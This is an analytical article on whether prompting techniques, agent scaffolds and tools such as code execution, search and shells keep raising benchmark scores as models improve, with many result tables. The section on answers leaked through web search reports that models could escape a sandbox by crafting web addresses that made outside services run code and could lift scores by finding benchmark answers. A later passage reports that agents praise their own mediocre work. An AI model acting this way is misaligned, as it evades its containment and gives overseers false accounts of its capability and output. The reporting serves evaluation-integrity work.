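Tree of Thoughts turns a chain of thought into a search, in which the model proposes several possible next steps, rates how promising each is, and continues from the best. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it on 100 puzzles in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 74% with the search. When GPT-4 instead wrote 100 separate chains for each puzzle, at least one was right in 49% of the puzzles, so some of the gain came from extra attempts.

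In Reflexion, the model attempts a task, gets feedback, writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) reported 91.0% on the short programming problems of HumanEval, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. The feedback came from tests the model wrote. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the model's tests more often passed wrong code, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion.

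### The same prompts on models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) tested whether such models still benefit from a prompt to think step by step. The study used 198 PhD-level science questions and asked each one 25 times per condition. In models without reasoning training, the prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In reasoning models, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt also made the reasoning models take 20–80% longer to answer.

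Answers could become less consistent even where the average rose. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 percentage points.

Science questions may not be the best place to look for a gain, because chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, according to an analysis of 20 benchmarks described in *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. But a small test on olympiad mathematics also found no benefit for a reasoning model. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) gave 39 problems to Grok-4.1 at four temperatures. With built-in reasoning on, the model gave 87 correct answers out of 156 without a step-by-step prompt and 85 with one. They stress that the better prompt changed with the temperature,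 but the difference between prompts was at most three problems out of 39 at any temperature.

With built-in reasoning switched off, Grok-4.1 answered correctly in 23 of 312 attempts across both prompts. Even if all 23 correct answers came from the step-by-step prompt, that would be 15% of the 156 attempts with that prompt, compared with 55% when reasoning was on. The built-in reasoning therefore improves accuracy much more than the prompt can alone.

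Solved examples can even do damage. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared three small models from 2024 on GSM8K:

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

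The examples raised the score of Llama, a general-purpose model, by 13.0 points and lowered that of Mathstral, which was trained for mathematical reasoning, by 9.6 points. When the examples were Mathstral's own solutions, its score recovered to as much as 85.5%. This suggests that the drop came from imitating someone else's style and format rather than from seeing worked steps. The three models are contemporaries, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of training and only indirect evidence about newer generations.

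*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) comes closer to the test described above. It compares five ways of prompting on 218 Python programming tasks, using three pairs of older and newer models. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the benefit of elaborate prompts shrank or turned negative. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, including examples in the prompt still helped substantially. The results for Mistral were mixed, but that pair compares a model of 7 billion parameters with one of 123 billion, so size changed along with the version. None of the six models was a dedicated reasoning model, so prompts can lose value even without that kind of training.

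The other three techniques have held up differently with newer models. Taking several attempts still helps. In the budget comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues described earlier, recent models scored about 4 points higher on Terminal-Bench when they chose the best of five runs, although they chose by judgement and not by majority vote.

Reflexion's gain seems to depend on where the feedback comes from. *RefineBench* (2025) had models revise their own answers over several turns. Without feedback, most models' scores stayed the same or fell by up to 2.5 points, and the commercial reasoning models gained at most 2.6. With explicit feedback on what to fix, most models improved substantially, and some came close to a perfect score within five turns. The gain from a loop that feeds back real test results is therefore more likely to last with stronger models than the gain from one that only tells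 the model to reconsider.

The evidence on Tree of Thoughts is indirect. Salah and Muneer note that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, learned to check and reflect on its own work during reinforcement learning. A model that can try a line of reasoning, reject it and go back within one response has less need for outside software to manage the search.

### A baseline that already contains the technique

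A reasoning prompt can produce a small gain even when reasoning still helps, because the model may also reason without the prompt. Measuring the benefit of reasoning requires a baseline in which the model answers without it, and such a baseline is increasingly hard to obtain. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the baseline.

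They measured the difference this makes with two baselines. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting improved the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one.

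The reason is that Qwen4-Max gave a long answer to 79% of the questions despite the instruction, and long answers from this model usually contained reasoning. Let w be the share of long answers. If these score about as well as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones about as well as forced answers, then:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

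The choice of baseline can determine whether stronger models appear to benefit more or less from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open models on GSM8K, the gain was 0.32 points smaller for each extra point of baseline accuracy if the baseline used requested answers, but 0.34 points larger if it used forced answers.

The requested baseline is the right one for deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt, because it is what the model would do without the addition. Meincke and colleagues' results are useful for this decision. Testing whether written reasoning still improves answers requires the forced baseline, though cutting a model off can disturb it in other ways. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

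### From fixed pipelines to 100 lines of code

Coding scaffolds went through a similar change. Agentless, which a team at the University of Illinois released in 2024, runs a fixed sequence of steps. It first has the model narrow down a bug's location, from files to functions to lines. It then samples several candidate fixes, runs tests on them and picks one. SWE-agent uses an open loop in which the model chooses every command, and supplies special tools for viewing and editing files. Mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, keeps the open loop but gives the model only a shell.

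Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified for each of these designs and several others:

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 | 3% |

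At face value, the scaffold mattered a great deal in 2024 and hardly at all with Opus 4.5. The fixed pipeline beat the open loop by 15.6 points with GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o often struggled to plan long repairs. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code came within four tasks of a much larger system on a set of 500.

However, the teams that reported these scores didn't all use the same model versions, reasoning settings or numbers of attempts. For example, the lowest score in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet row is dated June 2024, while at least some of the others used the version released that October. Without that score, the other five scaffolds range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of only 4.6 points. The number of scaffolds also affects the spread, because six scores will usually have a wider range than two.

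Including the 80.9% that Anthropic reported with its own scaffold widens the spread for Opus 4.5 to 4.1 points. That gap is 18% of mini-SWE-agent's failure rate, close to the 20% for GPT-4o. On this reading, better scaffolds still fix about the same share of failures, but the stronger model has fewer failures to fix. Anthropic's figure may also reflect other settings, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

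Contamination is another possible cause of the narrowing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated. A model that has memorized a published fix can solve the task in almost any scaffold.

A fairer comparison follows the same scaffolds from one model to the next. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this using leaderboard entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. OpenHands's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points to 5.5, and SWE-agent's from 9.6 to 4.1. The stronger model left fewer failures to fix, but the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that each scaffold removed also fell, from 29% to 16% for OpenHands and from 20% to 12% for SWE-agent. Fewer remaining failures therefore can't fully explain why these two leads shrank. For a third scaffold,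 listed as "Tools", the share barely changed, from 22% to 21%.

Minimal scaffolds have since become a common standard for comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that every current entry on the DeepSWE leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent.

### Tasks where the spread stays wide

Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiments with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. If reruns change 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's study, that 3.3-point drop could easily be chance. The DeepSeek models showed no steady trend. OpenCode helped the old DeepSeek-R1 only a little, the models in between more, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly at all.

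The pattern was the opposite on ProgramBench. In each task, the agent gets a working program without the source code and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Only the latest models did consistently better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the full set of 200 tasks, OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

One task was to recreate jq, a tool for processing data. In mini-SWE-agent, the model ran the original program 133 times without learning its main functions, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In Hu and colleagues' own scaffold, which adds file tools, planning and specialised helper agents, the model ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. On another task, the model ran the original only 3 times before writing its version in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 45 times in the larger scaffold. Only fairly capable models benefit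 from this kind of help. However, all ten models ran without extended reasoning, so the scaffold may have supplied some planning that the models would normally do themselves.

In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 data that Guo and colleagues collected, 20 models were run in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in the scaffold that Meta-Harness had evolved on the same tasks. Without that scaffold, the gap was still 16.7 points. Codex led Terminus 2, a simple terminal scaffold, by 14.4 points with GPT-5 and by 8.9 with GPT-5.2. Those leads equal 22% and 19% of Terminus 2's failures, so the lead shrank mostly because Terminus 2 failed less often with GPT-5.2.

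*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a prediction, made before any data were collected, that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. It compared a simple loop with two scaffolds that plan first, using five models on general-assistant tasks. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Opus 4.7. However, a software fault had interrupted many of the Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. Removing those runs raised the gap for Opus to 28 points, contrary to the prediction. On the easier questions, the gap fell from 13 points to 3 as the Claude models got stronger, as predicted.

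The experiment is limited evidence about stronger models for two reasons. The simple loop had different web tools from the other scaffolds, so planning wasn't the only difference between them. Every model also ran with reasoning switched off, which probably made a separate planning step help more than it would in normal use.

### The Ramp data

Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, ran coding models in their native scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only a shell. A blogger, micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results for 13 models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. These are the three largest and three smallest losses:

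| Model | Index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two strongest models in the table either gain or lose almost nothing, while the two weakest lose at least 9 points. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Terra have similar native scores but very different losses.

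The overall trend is weak. The index accounts for about 30% of the variation between models (R² = 0.304), and the p-value is 0.051. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.85. micjm reports running the test only once, but did so after noticing the pattern in the same chart, which makes the p-value misleadingly low.

GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder are the clearest exceptions. Their index scores differ by one point, but their losses differ by 9. One possible reason is that every developer's native scaffold is different. A model can lose little because it needs little help or because its native scaffold wasn't helping much. OpenAI models have two of the three biggest losses and Anthropic models have two of the three smallest, so the pattern may partly reflect the companies' scaffolds or how they train their models to use them. Testing all 13 models in one elaborate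 scaffold as well as the generic one would help separate these explanations.

### Absorbed, unnecessary or harmful

When a technique stops raising scores, it may be because the model now does the same thing unprompted, because the problem it solved has gone away, or because it has started to get in the way. An evaluator can often tell these apart with two tests, one that adds the technique and one that prevents the model from doing the same thing by itself:

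| What happened to the technique | Effect of adding it | Effect of preventing the behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed into training | Little or no gain | Large loss | A step-by-step prompt for a model that already reasons |
| Made unnecessary | Little or no gain | Little or no loss | A syntax check for a model that seldom writes broken edits |
| Turned harmful | Loss | Varies | Human-written examples for Mathstral |

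Qwen4-Max fits the first row. The prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by 2.7 points, while forcing an immediate answer lowered its score by 13.3 points compared with just asking for one.

The special tools that mini-SWE-agent left out are harder to classify. Better models may make fewer of the mistakes those tools guarded against. But developers also train models to work through a shell, as DeepSeek did with its Minimal mode, so a model may do well in a bare scaffold partly because it was trained in one.

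We can only say that a technique has become harmful if we have evidence that it once helped. Hu and colleagues found that compressing the context lowered ProgramBench scores by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They didn't test compression on older models, so it may never have helped on such tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in Ramp's generic scaffold than in its native one. The native scaffold may now be lowering its score, but a difference that small could also be due to chance.

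### Moving behind the model's interface

The ARC Prize Foundation expects the most general scaffold ideas to move behind the model's interface over time, so that users get them with an ordinary request. The history of chain-of-thought prompting supports this. *ARC-AGI-3* traces reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 back to that 2022 prompting technique.

A scaffold idea that is now built in behind a provider's interface may be in the model's weights or in software on the provider's servers. Step-by-step reasoning is largely in the weights. Compaction and the storage of earlier reasoning still rely on software, and GPT-6 Astra scored 35.9 points higher on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games when it had them, even at the highest effort level. The difference matters for transfer because another company can copy the software and try it with its own model, whereas an ability in the weights stays with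 the model that learned it. Guo and colleagues expect planning, tool use and recovery from errors to move into training, but don't expect scaffolds to disappear.

The foundation's claim is also hard to test if people call an idea general only after developers have adopted it. A fair test would require naming the ideas in advance. The searchable log in PRO-LONG is a good candidate because it is useful in any long task. If developers build that idea into models, the gain from the log should shrink in later generations. The gain hadn't yet shrunk in Fox and colleagues' experiments, where the log added at least 15.7 points for each of three models, including the much stronger Fable 5.

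### Whether absorption counts as transfer

Absorption is a failure by the transfer ratio, because the technique no longer adds anything to the new model. A team that keeps the technique pays for extra tokens and risks doing harm, so the ratio is the right measure when deciding what to leave in a prompt.

A forecaster has reason to see the same result as a success. If a scaffold shows what models will soon do without it, an older model in that scaffold should score about as well as a later model in a plain one. In the leaderboard data from Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% in OpenHands. Three months later, in the plainer mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 67.6%. OpenHands had given its users roughly the performance of the next model generation three months early.

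The newer models may have improved for unrelated reasons, so matching scores don't prove that they absorbed what OpenHands provided. The evidence of absorption is much stronger for chain-of-thought prompting, since newer models visibly reason in steps and do worse when an evaluator prevents it. For coding scaffolds, it is safer to measure the head start, meaning how long it takes newer models to match the scaffold's score. If a team plans to change models in three months, a scaffold like this one needs to recover its cost within that time.

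## Tools whose gains have carried over widely

Most scaffold changes help some models or tasks and do little for others. A few plain tools have a better record. A tool has transferred broadly if adding it raises scores:

- with models from several developers
- on several kinds of task
- with more than one generation of models.

A tool's gains have carried over widely if someone adding it to a new agent can reasonably expect a benefit, even if it doesn't help every time. Running code meets this standard, and so does a shell with file editing, at least for capable models. Search probably does too, although few tests isolate its effect. Notes kept outside the context window look promising, but the evidence comes mostly from games.

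### Running code

A language model that multiplies 48,637 by 7,912 on its own has to predict every digit of the answer correctly. With a code tool, the model still has to choose the right calculation, but it can write `print(48637 * 7912)`, have the scaffold run the program, and read the exact result, 384,815,944.

In *Program-aided Language Models* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues prompted Codex, at that time an OpenAI model for writing code, to express its reasoning as a Python program. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 66% with chain-of-thought prompting to 72%. On a version with much larger numbers, it rose from about 23% to 61%.

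Code can also replace long series of repetitive actions. In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, each from a different developer, on tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. One kind of request is to find all the unavailable songs in a user's favourites and add them to a playlist. With code, the agent can write a loop instead of making each change with a separate tool call. All 11 models scored higher with code, by 3.1 to 19.9 points, and the average number of tool calls per task fell from 60 to 16.

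The size of these gains is uncertain. The benchmark has 323 tasks, but for nine of the models the published scores with code match whole numbers of tasks out of 284, which suggests that 39 tasks were left out. If those tasks were hard, the comparison overstates the gains. Gemini 3.5 Flash would still have gained 14 points if it had failed all 39 without code. Scores also barely changed on tasks where a model had the code tool but never used it, which again suggests that the code produced the gains.

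Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers visual tasks. Here the tools were a container for running code and a way to crop images:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 29.6% → 83.0% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
| BenchCAD (overlap with the correct 3D shape, from 0 to 1) | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.437 → 0.843 |
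| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 83.4% → 85.5% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 85.4% → 85.1% |

On Chartography, the tools removed about 75% of the failures for all three models, so the benefit didn't shrink as the models got better at reading charts unaided. The tools added little or nothing on GDP.pdf, where the models could already meet more than 80% of the grading criteria by reading the documents directly.

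### Searching for and retrieving documents

A model's training data can't include a court ruling issued after its training. With a search tool, the model writes a query and bases its answer on the matching pages the scaffold returns. Retrieval from a company's files works the same way.

Toolformer, which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023, learned when to call tools. The researchers had a model insert tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained the model on that text. With a Wikipedia search tool, Toolformer answered factual questions better than other models of its size, but it still trailed GPT-3, which was about 26 times larger.

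Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test for search. It consists of 2,500 expert-level questions that a quick web search isn't supposed to answer. The figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come from a table of developers' results in R&D World (2026), a trade publication, and the others from Anthropic:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
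| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Every model does better with tools, but the strongest, Fable 5.1, gains the least, and tools remove the smallest share of its failures. It may already know more of what the other models had to look up. Its remaining failures may also include more questions that searching can't help with.

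Anthropic gave its latest models both web search and code execution, so these gains can't be credited to search alone. *TUMIX* (2025) tested the two tools separately on the same exam with an older setup. On the first attempt, an agent without tools scored 20.8%, one with search 21.7% and one with code 21.2%. Three agents with both tools scored between 20.8% and 23.0%. The gains in the table are much larger, perhaps because the newer models are better at using tools.

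In the Meta-Harness experiments, plain keyword search raised five models' average score on olympiad problems by 3.4 points, which is better evidence for the effect of retrieval alone.

Retrieval also helps agents locate relevant code. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ordinary text search with text search plus tools for looking up a codebase's structure. The extra tools raised accuracy at locating the relevant code from 11.4% to 21.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 28.9% to 31.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

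### A shell with file editing

A shell lets an agent install software and search, edit and run files. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry task in which a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. Nobody had built a chemistry tool for the model, but it installed Java, downloaded a program that converts chemical names into structures, and worked from the structures.

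Early evidence for coding came from SWE-agent in 2024, where a plain shell produced about half of GPT-4 Turbo's gain and special commands produced the rest. The success of mini-SWE-agent suggests that later models still need the shell but don't need most of those commands.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a shell helps outside programming. They ran seven models from six developers with and without a sandbox, an isolated computer with a shell, a file editor and internet access:

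| Type of task | Average gain (points) | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.1 | 6 of 7 |
| Physics | 4.7 | 7 of 7 |
| Following precise instructions | 3.9 | 5 of 7 |
| Chemistry | 2.6 | 6 of 7 |
| Questions about long documents | 2.0 | 6 of 7 |
| Biomedicine | −0.4 | 4 of 7 |

The gains in instruction following are the most surprising, because those tasks require ordinary text. One task required three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. A model wrote a program that combined sentence fragments and found 363 sets that met both conditions.

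Scores fell in 8 of the 42 combinations of model and task type. Four of those declines were in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which lost 13.5 points in mathematics. The other six models gained in 32 of 36 combinations.

The form of the interface seems to affect an agent's efficiency more than its success rate. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared several ways for coding agents to act, including shell commands, a set of small dedicated tools, and Python programs. Agents that acted by writing code succeeded about as often as the others but took 41.6% fewer steps and had 56.3% lower token costs.

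### Notes outside the context window

Suppose an agent spends two days moving a company's software to a new server and discovers that the tests fail unless the database starts first. Compaction might drop this detail when it shortens the history. If the agent writes the detail in a file, it can still look it up after the original discussion has left its context window.

The best evidence comes from the searchable log in PRO-LONG, which helped three models from two developers on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The scaffold wrote this log automatically, and the agent's own notes helped much less.

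In a related test with long documents, Cheng and colleagues gave all seven models the sandbox and put the documents either in the prompt or in files. The average score was 35.6% with the documents in the prompt and 49.6% with them in files. But that 14-point gain is largely due to some models doing very poorly when they had both the sandbox and the documents in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11.9% in that setup, but 60.5% with the documents in the prompt and no sandbox. Compared with having the documents in the prompt and no sandbox, using the sandbox with the documents in files added only 1.3 points for Claude and 2.0 on average.

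The clearer benefit was lower token use. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 90,000 tokens per question when it had the documents in its prompt and no sandbox, and 25,000 when it could search them as files. The test involved reading files that someone else supplied, which is easier than deciding what to write down.

OpenAI's Codex can now keep searchable notes between context windows, according to The Next Web (2026). It remains to be tested whether such notes help as much in office work or programming as the log did in games.

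### Why these gains travel

These tools supply information the model doesn't have, such as the exact result of a calculation or the contents of a file. Two experiments suggest that the gains come from this information rather than from the model working more carefully.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two reasoning models on long chains of unfamiliar steps and found that seeing a correct program didn't help them unless they could run it. After a model had completed a step by running a program, the experimenters left the program and its output in context but told the model it could run nothing more. Both models then got fewer than 1% of answers right, even with chances to reflect and revise.

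The study of structural tools also tested placebo tools, which differed from the real ones only in what they returned. For most models, accuracy with the placebo tools was within 1.1 points of accuracy with text search alone, so almost all of the gain came from the information the real tools returned, not from having more tools to call.

Python and common shell commands have also changed little since 2022, and models are trained on huge numbers of examples of both. A scaffold's own editing format has neither advantage, which may be why agents can keep a shell through several changes of model while the special commands around it are added and dropped.

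Developers also train newer models to use these tools, which raises an objection. If the model had to learn to use the tool, part of the gain belongs to the model. Cheng and colleagues' work with Qwen3-4B, the model that did worse in the sandbox, shows how large that part can be. They trained it with reinforcement learning on general reading tasks, once inside the sandbox and once without it. The table gives its scores in mathematics, which was not among the training tasks:

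| Qwen3-4B | Without sandbox | With sandbox | Effect of the sandbox (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 32.5% | −13.5 |
| After training without the sandbox | 48.5% | 33.1% | −15.4 |
| After training in the sandbox | 51.0% | 53.3% | +2.3 |

Training in the sandbox turned a large loss into a small gain, so the objection holds for this model. The trained model also improved by 5.0 points without the sandbox, but in chemistry it still did 5.5 points better with the sandbox than without it.

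On one set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored about 40% when it could use its tools and about 15% when the researchers disabled them. Training had taught the model when to call a calculator, and the calculator did the arithmetic. A tool's gain should therefore transfer best to models trained to use similar tools. A small or older model without that training may gain nothing.

### Tools that go unused or do harm

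An agent can have a tool and never use it. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four small and medium-sized open models on a personal computer. In one of the scaffolds tested, the model made no tool calls in 21 of 72 runs. Qwen3-4B had a related problem before its training. It took almost twice as many turns in the sandbox as the stronger models, but spent less than 3% of them on calculations and a similar share on working with files. A zero gain in such cases shows that the model can't use the tool yet, so an evaluator should count tool calls before concluding that the tool is useless.

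Some models sensibly ignore a tool. In E-Bench, most of the tasks that models solved without the optional code tool were easy and needed few actions.

A badly designed tool can be worse than none. In SWE-agent's interface experiments, an agent with no special search command solved 15.7% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks. A command that listed all matches in a short summary raised the solve rate to 18.0%, but one that showed matches one at a time lowered it to 12.0%. Agents with the second command tended to step through every match and use up their budget.

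Even a useful search tool can distract a model. *FormalProofBench* (2026), which tests models on writing computer-checked proofs of graduate-level mathematics, reports that some models repeatedly searched for lemmas that don't exist. Stronger models tended to run a draft proof early and search only when they found a gap.

Large collections of tools probably make such problems worse, since every tool adds text to the prompt and gives the agent another way to go wrong. The size of that effect is unclear because none of these experiments varied only the number of tools. Adding tools one at a time shows which ones improve results, and the rest can be removed.

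### Answers leaked through web search

Search can also raise a score by finding the benchmark's answers, which is why Liu and Han discarded their early coding runs. Such a gain doesn't carry over to questions whose answers aren't online.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from such a source. It also let the model open only addresses that had appeared in its search results or on pages it had visited. Internal tests had found that a model could otherwise escape the sandbox by constructing web addresses that made outside services run its code. Anthropic doesn't say how many answers it marked wrong because of the review, so readers can't tell how much difference the review made.

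Blocklists also miss pages that nobody has thought to list. A stronger check is to compare the gain from search on old questions with the gain on new ones whose answers have never been published. If search helps only on the old questions, leaked answers are the likely reason.

### Different results with the same tools

Two agents with the same tools can still have different scaffolds. In a preregistered study, for example, Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA's general-assistant questions. The first scaffold was a simple loop. In the second, the model took turns as a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that checked the answer. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out.

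These are the scores on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a fault in the web tool interrupted:

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

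The largest difference was 28 points, for Opus 4.7 between the simple loop and the scaffold with a rater. These two setups had different tools as well as different control loops, so the control loop alone may not account for the whole difference. The 28 points may also be too high. Runs were interrupted only when the search tool failed to fetch a page, so leaving out the interrupted runs may have removed some of the hardest questions from the two planning scaffolds. Counting every interrupted run as wrong reduces the difference to 14 points, which is probably too low.

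The second and third scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how each scaffold organised the work. For Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5, the scores differed by 1 to 4 points, which could be due to chance. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater (95% interval 17 to 36), whereas Gemini scored 11 points lower (4 to 19). One possible reason is that Haiku wrote poor plans and needed something to catch its mistakes, while Gemini's plans were good enough to follow without interruption.

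The simple loop had the lowest score with every model except Haiku, even though it averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on these questions, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds. The results show that a team can choose well-proven tools and still lose many points by organising the work in a way that doesn't suit its model. They don't show how much the tools themselves contributed, because every agent in the study had tools.

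## Judging whether the gain will reach real use

Even for tools that help many models, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. Deployment changes the requests, the software and how people judge the results. People also have to read the agent's work, and users have to pay and wait for it.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Users often write short, vague requests, and a scaffold that helps an agent follow a detailed bug report may do nothing for these. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, in which one task is just an error trace followed by the word "fix". Epoch AI describes the tasks as deliberately ambiguous and drawn from real Cursor sessions.

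Agents doing ordinary work often have no test to show whether they have finished. A scaffold can ask the model to check its own work, but Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst in design and other work that has no definitive test. A checking loop that raises scores on a coding benchmark may therefore add expense elsewhere without improving the results.

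The surrounding software keeps changing too. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor tracks failed tool calls in live use. Some come from outages at outside services, and others from searches that time out in very large codebases. Users also switch models partway through a conversation, which leaves the new model with a history of calls to tools it may not have. Few benchmarks include these failures or model switches.

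### Everyday requests in five scaffolds

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary use. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by topic and had developers build 100 tasks from the common patterns. In one task, the agent must pick a restaurant for a group. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email mentions a private event there that evening. Most tasks include well over a hundred files, many of them irrelevant or out of date. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety.

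The December version covers 19 models, five scaffolds and 84,600 attempts, up from 12 models and 53,100 attempts in November. Averaged over the 18 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the pass rates are nearly equal, but the rows for single models are not:

| Model | pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
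| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 38.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.9% | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.9% | 37.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 35.4% | 19.6% |
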